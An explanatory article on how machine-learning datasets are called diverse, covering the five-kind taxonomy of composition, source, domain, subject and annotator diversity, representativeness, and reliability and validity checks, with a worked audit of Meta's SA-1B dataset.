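# How dataset diversity is categorised and audited in machine learning: composition, source, domain, subject and annotator diversity

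## What does it mean to call a dataset diverse?

In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of examples used to train or test a model. Dataset diversity is variety in what the examples contain, where they come from, what field they belong to, which people they show, or who labelled them. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) drew up this list of five kinds in *Position* after reviewing 135 image and text datasets whose makers had presented them as diverse. A dataset can be diverse in one of these ways and uniform in another, so readers learn little from the word "diverse" alone.

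Suppose a company wants a model that recognises road signs, and gathers 1,000 street photographs, each with a one-line caption. Each photograph and its caption form one instance, the usual name for a single item in a dataset. Annotators look at the instances and attach labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give ("stop", "no entry", "no sign"). The curator is the person or team who designs the dataset, deciding where to photograph, which pictures to keep and what the annotators should mark.

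The company could use these photographs as a training set. A program then runs the model on them repeatedly and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. Researchers use a benchmark to compare models rather than train them. It is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule, such as the percentage of signs named correctly. Its instances should be absent from the training set, since otherwise a model might score well only because it memorised them.

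### Why gaps in the data matter

A model tends to do worst on what it has seldom seen. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that match pictures with text. Some were trained only on web images with English captions, which was then the common practice, and others on images with captions in any language, machine-translated into English. All the models saw the same number of image–text pairs. The English-only models tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries. One, for example, took the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. On Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from 63 countries, the English-only models identified 62.4% of the objects from the richest homes and 29.9% of those from the poorest. Training on images with captions in any language narrowed that gap from 32.5 percentage points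 to 27.4.

A benchmark with the same gap will not reveal the failure. ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, consists mostly of pictures from a few Western countries. The English-only models scored higher on it, 70.4% against 68.2%, so a developer who tested only on ImageNet would have chosen one of them. But they scored lower on landmarks from 84 countries, 43.8% against 49.5%.

*Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that plans to release a sign-reading model in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the United Kingdom, but tests it only on American signs. British signs follow a different standard, so there is no reason to expect the model to work there, and even in Indonesia and Japan good performance would be a guess. Bergman and colleagues think such gaps may be a greater problem in test data than in training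 data, because they are hard to detect and can inflate scores. They also cite *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis systems, in which a better test set exposed poor results on darker-skinned faces. Similarly, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score can be irrelevant or even misleading when the test is only weakly linked to the ability it is meant to measure.

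### A common word, seldom defined

In 2024, 13% of new papers in the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of research on language processing, had "diverse" or "diversity" in the title or abstract, almost five percentage points more than in 2023. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and counts 4,357 such papers since 1990. It also reviews 269 recent papers with the word in the title. Of these, 82 used it in its everyday sense of "different from one another", and 188 measured diversity in some way. Most of the papers took it for granted that diversity is valuable.

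Dataset papers are similarly loose in how they use the term. Only 52.9% of the datasets that Zhao and colleagues reviewed came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026) finds that papers still often leave diversity undefined or define it differently from one another. Papers that don't define diversity tend to substitute other properties for it.

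### Size, balance and bias

Size is the easiest substitute for diversity, but a large dataset isn't necessarily diverse. A camera fixed to one lamp post for a year would take a huge number of photographs of the same street. Some curators still argue that scale brings diversity. Zhao and colleagues cite JHU-Crowd, a dataset of crowd photographs whose makers wrote that the large number of images itself increased the diversity of backgrounds and scenarios. Zhao and colleagues accept that scale can help make content more varied, but deny that diversity follows automatically.

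In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) tested whether countries with more pictures in a dataset also had more varied ones. They took web photographs of 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags, and used a language model to infer the country from each caption. In one large dataset, Re-LAION2B-en, the average rank correlation between number of pictures and variety was 0.54, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Countries with more pictures usually had somewhat more variety, but how much depended heavily on what the pictures showed. The correlation was 0.93 for valleys, 0.60 for roads and only 0.25 for apartments. Norway had more pictures than Mexico but less variety. Its captions tended to mention mountains, scenic views and bridges, while the Mexican ones also mentioned policing, the state and migrants.

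Balance is how evenly instances are spread across categories. It is one part of diversity, along with the number of categories and the differences between them, so using it as a measure of diversity as a whole can mislead. A set of five hundred photographs from Leeds and five hundred from Manchester is balanced but covers only two English cities. A set from thirty countries, with a third of the pictures from one of them, is less balanced but much more varied.

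Balance also applies only to the attribute that the curator chose to balance. XM3600, a benchmark of captioned photographs, has 100 images for each of 36 languages. Pouget and colleagues had their models match its pictures with its captions and found no statistically significant difference between English-only and worldwide training, although the two had differed clearly on the landmark and household tests. They concluded that testing many languages is not enough to test knowledge of many cultures.

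Bias here means a systematic pattern in the data that leads a model to wrong or unfair answers. Adding variety can remove such a pattern, leave it unchanged or create a new one. Suppose the company adds photographs from Jakarta to its London collection, and all the Jakarta pictures show rain. The dataset now covers two cities, but a model can learn to tell them apart by the wet roads.

Sourget and colleagues found a similar problem when they worked with more than 100,000 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital that had used two scanners. A radiology resident told them that scanners were the main source of diversity in practice. But training on images from both scanners led to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an incidental clue instead of the signs of disease. Models trained on images from only one scanner still did considerably worse on the full test set, so variety helped overall.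 Jerone Andrews, a co-author of the review of 135 datasets, said likewise in AIhub's *Interview with Jerone Andrews* (2024) that a larger dataset may contain a wider range of things and also new misleading correlations.

### Representativeness

Of the four, representativeness is the hardest to distinguish from diversity. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses the statistical definition, in which a sample is representative if it contains the key characteristics of a population in similar proportions. Representativeness is therefore a relation between a dataset and something outside it. The countries in a set of street photographs can be counted from the set alone, but showing that the set is representative requires specifying a population, such as the world's streets, its drivers or its road signs, and knowing how that population breaks down.

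Where outside statistics existed, Basu and colleagues compared each country's share of the pictures of something, such as roads, with its real share. They called a country overrepresented if its share of the pictures was at least 1.5 times its real share, and underrepresented if it was lower by the same factor. For roads, 38.0% of countries were overrepresented and 23.9% were underrepresented.

A representative sample can be less diverse than one deliberately balanced across groups. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, show this with a population in which one ethnic group makes up 40% and three others 20% each. The same applies to the street photographs. If a country has 40% of its streets in one region and 20% in each of three others, a representative set of 1,000 photographs has 400 from the largest region and 200 from each of the rest.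 A set with 250 from each region is more diverse, in the sense of an even spread, but it misrepresents how the country's streets are distributed.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga treat an even spread across groups and a match to a population as two rival concepts of diversity, so a writer who calls a dataset diverse because it matches a population is not simply making a mistake. They also note that most measures of evenness give the same score to a dataset with group shares of 60%, 20%, 20% and 0% as to one with shares of 0%, 20%, 20% and 60%. The score does not depend on which group is missing, though that may be what people most want to know when one group has a history of exclusion.

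In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) compared two kinds of sample drawn from American census records. They drew samples of 31,306 working Californians and trained a simple model to predict income on each. One kind of sample matched the state's proportions of age, sex and race. The other kind, which they call coverage, deliberately favoured unusual people, and they drew it by two different methods. They measured the spread over nine racial categories with entropy, which rises as the categories become more even. The proportional sample scored 1.18, and the coverage samples scored 1.82 and 1.94.

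Within California, the miniature gave a smaller average error (0.792) than the coverage method later tested elsewhere (0.832). Across the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage model did better in 41 of the 50 places. It also did better on both measures of fairness between White and Native American Californians. This benefit depends on the data, because the coverage method selects people who have few close neighbours in the recorded features. It will miss a small group whose recorded features are much like everyone else's.

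A proportional sample can also make a benchmark a poor test for smaller groups. Bergman and colleagues imagine a Portuguese hate speech detector meant for use wherever people speak the language. A random draw from the web would be overwhelmingly Brazilian, so the overall score would barely reflect how well the detector works in Portugal, Angola or Mozambique. Usage differs between countries. The word "bicha", for example, is a slur in Brazil but means a queue in Portugal. A fair test may require far more text from Portugal and Africa than population alone would justify.

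Claims of representativeness are often as loose as claims of diversity. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, and 32 from ICCV 2021, its counterpart in computer vision. About 9% of the NeurIPS papers and 6% of the ICCV papers asserted that their data were representative without giving a reason. One described a sample of Wikipedia passages as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". Representativeness in the sense of coverage appeared in 61% of the NeurIPS papers and 84% of the ICCV papers, but in the sense of a miniature of the population in only 14% and 31%. Many researchers who discuss what their data represent are evidently thinking of variety, which helps to explain why representativeness and diversity are conflated.

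Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the confusion back more than a century. They call "representative" a suitcase word because it can mean typical, proportionate, broad in coverage or inclusive. They use *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, as a cautionary example. Helen and Robert Lynd wanted to study a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but they chose one with few Black or foreign-born residents and left the Black residents out of their results, and newspapers still treated the book as a portrait of the nation.

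Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" is a word that "can rarely stand alone", and that it misleads unless the writer specifies how, and to what extent, the data are representative. It is reasonable to ask the same of writers who call a dataset "diverse". A diversity audit systematically checks what a dataset contains and documents against what its makers claim for it. Curators can do this before release, reviewers can do it when they judge a dataset paper, and outside researchers can do it for any dataset they can access.

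## What are the five kinds of diversity, and where does the list come from?

The five kinds come from curators' own descriptions of their datasets. Zhao and colleagues gathered papers that introduced datasets, noted what each paper's authors seemed to mean by diversity, and grouped the meanings, rather than starting from a theory of what ought to vary. They presented the review at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, where it won a best paper award, according to AIhub.

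### How the reviewers built the list

Zhao and colleagues searched papers from the main conferences in four fields: computer vision (CVPR, ICCV and ECCV), language processing (the conferences in the ACL Anthology), machine learning (NeurIPS, including its track for datasets and benchmarks) and fairness (FAccT and AIES). The search ran up to September 2022. They looked for words beginning with "divers" or "bias" in titles and abstracts, and kept the papers that introduced new datasets or annotations. They then screened these by hand, discarding papers that were not in English, were not mainly research, or mentioned diversity or bias for reasons unrelated to making the dataset. They drew 135 datasets at random from those that remained.

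Three of the four authors, Dora Zhao, Jerone Andrews and Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, next coded the datasets, meaning that they assigned each one to categories according to written rules. They first coded the same three datasets separately, discussed where they differed, and revised the rules. They then divided the other 132 among themselves. Each also proposed themes individually, and the group discussed these and merged them into larger categories.

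Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the coders agreed, and three shared datasets would have been too few to give a useful figure. Readers cannot tell whether a second coder would have made the same choices for the other 132. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025), which classifies collections of instructions for language models, shows that such a check is feasible. It reports agreement between independent classifications of all 129 of its datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.829 for the type of publisher, 0.813 for how the prompts were produced and 0.857 for domain.

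### The list and its counts

The table gives the definitions, counts and examples from the review.

| Kind | What varies | Datasets | Text example | Image example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | What an instance contains, such as language, vocabulary, objects, background, viewpoint, resolution or pose | 58 | X-CSQA: questions in several languages | Nutrition5k: dishes with different ingredients, portion sizes and complexity |
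| Source | Where instances come from, by website or by place | 26 | ConvoSumm: newspaper comments, Reddit, StackExchange and email threads | CropHarvest: crop data from several countries |
| Domain | Topic area, such as academic discipline or artistic style | 18 | S2-VLUE: scientific papers from 19 disciplines | TVR: clips from six television shows of different genres |
| Subject | The people shown or described, by gender, race, age, skin tone, nationality, income, language and so on | 16 | SynthBio: invented biographies balanced by gender and nationality | VFP290K: images of fallen people, with participants of different ages and skin colours |
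| Annotator | The backgrounds of the people who label, such as demographics, expertise or politics | 2 | Bajer: posts labelled for misogyny by people of different genders, ages, occupations and regions | None |

One dataset can have several kinds of diversity. Drive&Act, a video dataset of driver behaviour, is listed under source, domain and subject diversity. The five counts add up to 120, which is the number of labels, not datasets.

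Some datasets fit none of the five. Zhao and colleagues list 18 whose makers wanted to reduce bias in the data, and 14 meant to promote diversity or fairness in the applications built on them. For four more, the makers did not specify any kind. Many of these are in the sample because the search accepted "bias" as well as "diversity". Zhao and colleagues say all 135 datasets were presented as more diverse, but in their tables they mark some as concerned solely with bias.

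Because the datasets were drawn at random, the counts are a fair guide to the pool, though the sample is small. Only two of the 135 datasets claimed annotator diversity, so such claims were rare, but the exact rate is uncertain because a true share anywhere between about 0.2% and 5% could easily have produced that result. The counts also reflect only what curators wrote about, which may differ from what they achieved or what mattered most for their models. The low count for annotators is therefore not evidence that annotators' backgrounds have little effect on labels.

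Zhao and colleagues say that they are not prescribing a definition. They derived their taxonomy inductively, from the cases they read. Such a list can show that curators used "diverse" in at least these five senses, but not that there is no sixth, that the five are of equal weight, or that a good dataset needs all of them. A kind of variety that curators neglected before 2023 would have left little trace in the sample, however important it was. The counts also don't cover practice since then.

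The search words also limit the pool, because they miss any curator who wrote "varied" or "multilingual" but never "diverse" or "bias". Estève and colleagues tested a similar risk in their own survey by reading 100 extra papers that used words such as "variety", "balance" and "entropy". Most added nothing new. The exception was "balance", which some papers used for the spread of instances over classes without connecting it to diversity.

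*What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (2024) reviews only claims that a set of languages is structurally diverse, and it also selects papers by their wording. It includes papers that call their languages typologically "diverse" but not those that call them "different", because languages can be different and still much alike, as Dutch and German are. The resulting set of claims is more clearly defined than one from a search for any mention of diversity or bias, but it covers only one part of composition.

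### How curators obtained the data

Zhao and colleagues also sorted the datasets by collection method. This differs from source diversity, since a curator can copy text from one website or from fifty.

The two most common methods were web scraping and derivation, with 47 datasets each. Web scraping means downloading material that people posted online for other purposes, such as the tweets in many languages collected for Mega-COV. Derivation means building on an existing dataset. Localized Narratives, for example, adds new annotations to pictures from four older collections.

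For 20 datasets, the researchers collected the data themselves, often with special equipment. For the Waymo Open Dataset, they drove sensor-carrying vehicles around Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. Thirteen datasets were synthetic, with instances generated by a program. Nine were crowdsourced, meaning that people outside the research team supplied the instances. EPIC-KITCHENS, for example, consists of video that 32 volunteers recorded in four countries. These counts are approximate because some datasets combined methods and a few of the 135, such as Dollar Street, are missing from the lists by method.

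The method used to build a dataset limits which kinds of diversity a curator can add. New annotations on old pictures can bring in a wider range of annotators, but the pictures still come from the same places. Web scraping is fast and cheap, but search engines tend to return typical views of a thing, which narrows composition. Synthetic generation gives the curator direct control over composition. GTA5 Crowd Counting, for example, has 400 scenes under seven kinds of weather, all produced with a video game. But game scenes may differ from real ones in ways that affect a model trained on them.

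### Where the kinds overlap

Language counts as composition when it describes the text and as subject diversity when it describes the people in the data. Zhao and colleagues put X-CSQA under composition because its questions come in several languages, but they also list language as a characteristic of human subjects. In a photograph of a Polish speaker beside an English road sign, English falls under composition and Polish under subject diversity.

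Countries raise the same difficulty, because a country can describe either the source of the data or its subject. A picture of a Brazilian tourist in Leeds has a British source and a Brazilian subject. The countries in CropHarvest are sources, while those in SynthBio are the nationalities of the people in the biographies. Dollar Street is in both lists, which seems right because its photographs vary in country and household income.

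Genre is harder to place because it can refer to subject matter or to style. The genres of television shows in TVR count as domain diversity. But Zhao and colleagues also give genre as one meaning of "variety across writing styles", which sounds more like composition. Their example is MAD, a film dataset that they list under both kinds.

They are also inconsistent about source and domain. S2-VLUE is their text example of domain diversity, but their full list puts it under source, not domain. Elsewhere they credit nine text datasets with source diversity for drawing on "various topic domains or websites". Topic and website often go together, since a site about cookery contains mostly recipes, but one can vary without the other. A curator could take recipes from ten sites, or ten topics from one encyclopedia.

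The small annotator category includes a doubtful case. Lei, Berg and Bansal (2021), in *MTVR*, describe a collection of 218,000 English and Chinese queries, each asking for a particular moment in a television clip. They hired translators to extend an English dataset, and they advertise the result as having "diverse annotations". They chose the translators with a five-question test of Chinese and of the translation task, which 44 of 99 workers passed. The body of the paper doesn't report the translators' ages, regions or other background, and the Chinese queries had to mean exactly the same as the English ones. The diversity is in the language of the annotations, which is closer to composition. On that reading, Bajer is the only dataset of the 135 that clearly fits the definition of annotator diversity.

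The list is also harder to apply in specialised fields. Sourget and colleagues restate the five kinds in their study of chest X-rays, but limit source to the location of data collection and drop websites. They chose to examine content and demographics. Their radiology resident thought the scanner contributed most to diversity, but it has no settled place in the list. It affects how the image looks, which falls under composition, and is also part of where the image came from, which falls under source. They combined it with age, sex and the angle of the X-ray into a single score for metadata, the recorded facts about each image.

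### One dataset, sorted five ways

*CaSiNo*, a dataset of negotiations, shows how much a judgement about diversity depends on the kind being considered. Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) recruited 846 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants bargained in pairs over extra food, water and firewood for an imaginary camping trip, producing 1,030 written dialogues.

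The dataset's composition is limited in that every dialogue is in English and concerns the same three goods. To add variety, the researchers randomly assigned which item each person needed most and asked participants to prepare reasons from their own experience, such as needing more water for a hike. An earlier dataset, DealOrNoDeal, had people divide up books, balls and hats with no backstory, and most of its conversations were little more than exchanges of offers. The camping dialogues, by comparison, contain small talk, emotion and argument.

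CaSiNo is narrow in source and domain. All the participants came through one website and were in the United States, and the only topic is the camping trip. The annotator pool is also small, with three experts labelling 396 of the dialogues for persuasion strategies such as showing empathy or appealing to fairness.

Subject diversity is the hardest kind to apply to CaSiNo, because the participants wrote the dialogues and were neither the topic nor the annotators. They reported their age, gender, ethnicity and education and took two personality tests, and Chawla and colleagues describe them as diverse in both demography and personality. Zhao and colleagues list CaSiNo under subject diversity, although they cite it in the introduction to their review as an example of recruiting varied annotators.

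The list has no category for authors, which is a serious gap for text. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025) point out in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* that people's word choice and grammar depend on their social identity and situation, and that models trained mainly on standard language often do worse on other varieties. They want researchers to consider the backgrounds of the people who produce the data as well as its annotators. An auditor who uses the five-part list should record authors separately, or at least make clear that "subject" includes them.

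### Other ways of sorting

Estève and colleagues organise diversity around four questions: why it is desirable, what it applies to, where researchers measure it (at which stage of building a system), and how they measure it. The most common stage was the system's output, used in 86 of the 188 papers that measured diversity. Under "why", they separate ethical reasons, such as serving speakers of all languages equally, from practical ones, such as better performance. The five-part list does not cover why diversity is desirable or at which stage it is measured.

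Their "what" is closest to the five kinds and has three classes. In-text diversity (119 papers) concerns properties of the text itself, such as words, sentence structure and meaning. Meta-linguistic diversity (51 papers) concerns labels that apply to a whole text, including its language, genre, domain and author. Processing diversity (24 papers) concerns what people or programs do with the data. This last class includes annotators, but also things that are not part of a dataset, such as the models in a combined system.

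This scheme includes authors, and it groups language and genre together as labels on texts. Estève and colleagues built it from language-processing papers, so it is less useful for images and has no obvious category for camera angles or scanners. It also puts genre, domain and author into one class, though an auditor would usually want to check each separately.

Its most useful feature for an audit is that it requires naming both the elements, which are the things to count, and the categories, which are the groups they fall into. Estève and colleagues cite a study of how travel restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of languages in each country's tweets, where the tweets were the elements and the languages were the categories. Naming both would settle several of the overlaps above. A claim about photographs grouped by the country where the photographer stood is about source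 diversity, while a claim about people grouped by nationality is about subject diversity. The rule has limits, since many researchers skip categories and compare sentences with one another directly.

*Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) classifies measurements, not claims, into five groups. One is diversity, and the others are distance (how far apart two instances are), density (how tightly instances cluster), tendency (typical values and their spread, such as average sentence length) and association (what occurs together, such as the words "woman" and "smile"). An auditor could use several groups to study one kind of diversity. For example, the distances between photographs and the density of clusters are both relevant to composition.

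Mitchell and colleagues note that one of their density measures could also count as a distance measure, and that measures of duplication, readability and noise fit none of their five groups. Their diversity group includes subset diversity, a measure for pictures of people that works only if characteristics such as the gender and race of those shown are already known. They also acknowledge that measuring the instances in a dataset leaves out how they were collected and the rules for judging them. The instances alone often do not show where they came from or who labelled them, so measuring source and annotator diversity depends on separate records.

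Nguyen and Ploeger would divide composition more finely. For text in a single language, they distinguish variety in vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure, and treat topic, genre and social variation as further dimensions. Some of these tend to increase together, since a wider range of meanings usually requires a wider vocabulary. But Nguyen and Ploeger warn against using a broad name for a narrow measurement, citing a study that used the term "instruction diversity" but measured only differences in meaning.

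Composition is the largest of the five kinds and covers properties as different as vocabulary and focal length, so two datasets can both have composition diversity without varying in any of the same ways. Nguyen and Ploeger advise choosing the dimensions that matter for the task, because no dataset needs to be highly diverse in all of them.

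## How can a claim of diversity be defined and tested?

Naming the kind of diversity makes a claim more specific but does not show that the claim is true. To test it, Zhao and colleagues borrow a procedure from measurement theory, which social scientists use to measure things they cannot observe directly. The curator defines the property, chooses something observable to stand in for it, and then checks how well the stand-in measures the property.

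In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, as an example of a construct, an abstract property that cannot be measured directly. Researchers infer it from indicators, observable facts such as income, education and occupation. Operationalising the construct means choosing the indicators and how to combine them. Each choice rests on an assumption that may be wrong. For example, using income alone would underrate the status of a wealthy artist who earns little.

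For a dataset, the construct might be geographic diversity, and the indicator might be the number of countries in the photographs. Zhao and colleagues treat data collection as the measurement, so their checks apply both to how a curator gathered the instances and to the finished dataset.

### From a definition to something countable

Zhao and colleagues called a definition concrete if the paper stated it explicitly, kept to it throughout and listed the aspects that varied. One of their examples is the driving dataset Ithaca365, whose makers recorded a single 15-kilometre route repeatedly and listed what changed: the scene (urban, highway, rural or campus), the weather (snow, rain or sun), the time of day and the traffic. Readers can tell from this that the dataset covers varied weather but only one region.

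Similar wording can refer to different constructs. In the description of one video dataset, "diverse scenarios" referred to objects, backgrounds and whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. In the description of another, "diverse social scenes" referred to people, cultures and places such as kitchens and restaurants.

Curators can also agree on the construct but measure it differently. MOTSynth and JHU-Crowd both offer images in diverse weather, but MOTSynth has nine weather categories and JHU-Crowd has three. In YASO, a collection of reviews, between seven and ten crowdworkers judged the sentiment and the curators reported the majority view. Using the majority view is a reasonable way to get one answer, but it hides how much the workers differed. The curators also excluded workers who did badly on test questions with answers fixed in advance, which may have removed some who read the reviews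 differently.

People can disagree about what diversity means, as well as about which indicator to use. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as a contested construct because people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways, and they argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes about values. Similarly, a curator who wants an even spread across groups and a critic who wants a match to the population can look at identical counts and reach opposite conclusions about whether the dataset is diverse. More measurement won't settle that disagreement, so curators have to define diversity before they measure it.

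### Reliability

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) defines reliability as whether a measurement repeats and validity as whether it is correct. Test-retest reliability is the extent to which measurements made at different times agree, assuming the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that fast, so the fault probably lay in the model.

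For a scraped dataset, the equivalent is to run the scrape again. Andrews suggested to AIhub that a curator could collect posts from Twitter, repeat the same queries a week later and compare the results.

Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, did this with YouTube's search interface for researchers. He ran identical queries on six topics, including Brexit and the 2014 World Cup, 16 times over 12 weeks. The queries covered fixed periods in the past, so new uploads could not affect them, but by the end some collections shared only about 46% of their videos with the first one. Deletions did not explain the change, because videos missing from earlier results also appeared. The number of videos for each day stayed almost the same.

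The reliability of such a scrape therefore depends on the indicator. A curator who claimed variety in upload dates could get the same result from a second scrape, even if most of the videos were different. Variety in speakers or viewpoints might differ between scrapes, but Efstratiou did not test this. The curator would have to calculate the chosen indicator for each collection, because the overlap between collections doesn't measure it. A retest may also fail because the source has changed, even if the scrape is sound. Zhao and colleagues point out that an election can change what people write on Reddit.

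The usual check on human-labelled data is inter-annotator agreement, or how often annotators give the same label. However, high agreement can conflict with the aim of including varied annotators. Zhao and colleagues found agreement statistics for some of the text datasets they reviewed but none of the image datasets.

### Validity

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, supported by several kinds of evidence. One kind is content validity, the extent to which the indicators capture the whole construct. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) divides this into coverage, meaning which relevant things appear in a test set, and diversity, meaning how they appear. A road-sign benchmark would need every type of sign for coverage, and signs that are clean, dirty, tilted and half hidden for diversity. The paper treats every problem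 of content validity as a problem of coverage or diversity. Jacobs and Wallach's account is broader because it also includes whether the indicators have the right relationship to the construct. For instance, a simple count of countries gives a country with one photograph the same weight as a country with a thousand.

Convergent validity is the extent to which a measure agrees with other validated measures of the same construct. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing a new dataset with established measures of diversity, such as the Vendi Score, or with an older dataset. The company with the street photographs could compare datasets by training a model on its own pictures and testing it on an existing road-sign collection that uses the same labels. If the model did about as well on that collection as on unseen pictures from the company's own set, the two datasets would probably have similar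 distributions of signs.

Two datasets can be similar without being diverse, so two collections shot in sunny European cities would pass this test easily. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives false security, citing tools for predicting reoffending that all use arrests as a measure of crimes. If a curator claims *more* diversity than earlier datasets had, a perfect match would count against the claim. Better evidence would be that models trained on the new dataset do well on the old one, but badly the other way round. Differences in label quality or dataset size could also produce this result, so the curator would need to keep those equal.

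Discriminant validity is the extent to which a measure does not pick up other constructs. Zhao and colleagues note that if a curator defines diversity as the range of question types, the measure should be unrelated to the gender of the people in the pictures. If "how many" questions mostly accompanied pictures of men, the measure would partly track gender.

Their main example is the first Visual Question Answering (VQA) dataset, released in 2015, which pairs pictures with many types of question. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, showed that models could exploit the wording of a question and ignore the picture. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time, according to *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019). *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) reports that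 models overwhelmingly answered "2" to "how many" questions and "white" to "what color" questions.

Goyal and colleagues built a more balanced version with about twice as many image-question pairs, and every model they tested did significantly worse on it. The shortcut still partly worked, so *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* rearranged both versions to make the common answers in training differ from those in the test.

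This is a rather loose example of discriminant validity, because nobody compared a measure of diversity with a measure of something else. It does show that an accurate count of question types can still mislead, because a model could answer many of the different questions in the same way.

### How the 135 datasets measured up

Zhao and colleagues checked how far curators had followed steps like these. Their percentages have different bases.

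| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an explicit reason for needing diverse data | 52.9% | 102 datasets, after leaving out 33 coded as concerned only with bias |
| Discussed no drawback of the collection method | 74.8% | All 135 |
| Described quality control | 56.3% | All 135 |
| Gave details of annotation quality, such as training, attention checks or pay | 36.8% | Probably 95, after leaving out datasets to which this did not apply |
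| Relied on the performance of a newly proposed model as evidence | 48.5% | Not stated |

The denominator of the last percentage cannot be all 135 datasets, because 65 datasets would be 48.1% and 66 would be 48.9%. The count of 102 is also debatable, since Zhao and colleagues left out SynthBio because they judged it to be concerned only with bias, yet they use it as their text example of subject diversity.

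They coded only what appeared in the body of each paper, so details in an appendix or on a website did not count. The figures therefore measure what a reader would learn from the body of the paper, and probably underestimate what curators did. Space was one constraint on what papers reported. Only 40 of the 135 papers had a dataset as their main contribution, and the others also had to present a new model, task or algorithm.

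Some gaps in documentation make a diversity claim impossible to test. Papers on scraped datasets often omitted the search terms, without which nobody can repeat the scrape. Of the roughly 20 datasets collected in the real world, 13 lacked information on where and when the data was collected and who collected it.

Better model performance does not show that a dataset is more diverse. A model may improve after training on a new dataset because the data are more varied or because they contain a shortcut.

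### A worked case: Segment Anything

Zhao and colleagues tried their procedure on SA-1B, a dataset that Meta released after their search for papers had ended. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta made the dataset to train a model that picks out objects in pictures. It has 11 million photographs, which Meta licensed from a company that works with photographers, and 1.1 billion masks, each marking the pixels that belong to one object or part of an object.

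Mintun and colleagues present SA-1B as more geographically diverse than its predecessors. Zhao and colleagues break the diversity claims into five constructs: the country of each photograph, the wealth of that country, and the size, complexity and number of the objects. They praise the indicators as well defined, although each can fail.

Mintun and colleagues inferred each photograph's country from its short caption, which said what the photograph showed and where. A name recogniser, a program that finds names in text, picked out the places, which they then matched to a list of countries, then of provinces, then of cities. They acknowledge that "Georgia" could be the country or the American state. Since countries came first, a photograph from the American state captioned "a peach farm in Georgia" would be assigned to the country.

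Meta does not report how often such errors occurred. Basu and colleagues later tested a similar method on 5,000 web captions they had labelled by hand. The recogniser found 57% of the countries it should have found, and 76% of its answers were right. On 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with low GDP, including Botswana and Tajikistan, those figures fell to 21% and 49%. A language model with access to a place-name database scored at least 91% on both measures in both tests. Meta used a different recogniser and different captions, so its error rate may have been lower. But if its recogniser also missed places in poorer countries more often, SA-1B has a larger share of pictures from those countries than Meta estimated.

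Mintun and colleagues measured wealth by giving each photograph the World Bank income category of its country, merged into high, middle and low. A mansion and a shack in the same country therefore count as equally wealthy, whereas Dollar Street would distinguish them because it uses household income. Errors in the first indicator also carry over to this one. The misplaced peach farm, for example, would be counted as middle-income instead of high-income.

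**Size and complexity.** The size of an object is the square root of its mask's area divided by the area of the image, so a sign that fills 1% of a picture scores 0.1. This is size in the picture, and a nearby bottle can outscore a distant lorry. Complexity is

1 − (area of the mask ÷ area of its convex hull),

where the convex hull is the shape that a rubber band would make if stretched around the mask. A crescent scores well above 0 because the band leaves a gap along its inner curve. A stop sign and a plain round plate both score 0, whatever is printed on them.

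The number of objects in an SA-1B image is the count of its masks, which depends heavily on how people or programs draw them. One annotator may mark a pair of boots as one object, while another may mark it as two. The average rose from 20 to 44 masks per image during the first stage of labelling as the software improved. In the final stage, a model produced all the masks and could mark a whole object, a part of it and a part of that part. The finished dataset averages about 100 masks per image, 36 times as many as Open Images, an older dataset, but some of that difference comes from the labelling procedure rather than busier photographs.

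To support the claims about objects, Mintun and colleagues applied the same formulas to older datasets. SA-1B had more masks per image and a greater share of small and medium masks, while the shapes were broadly similar in complexity. Zhao and colleagues accept this comparison as evidence of convergent validity, but it shows only how the datasets differ on each formula. Testing whether a formula captures variety in objects would take a second, independent measure.

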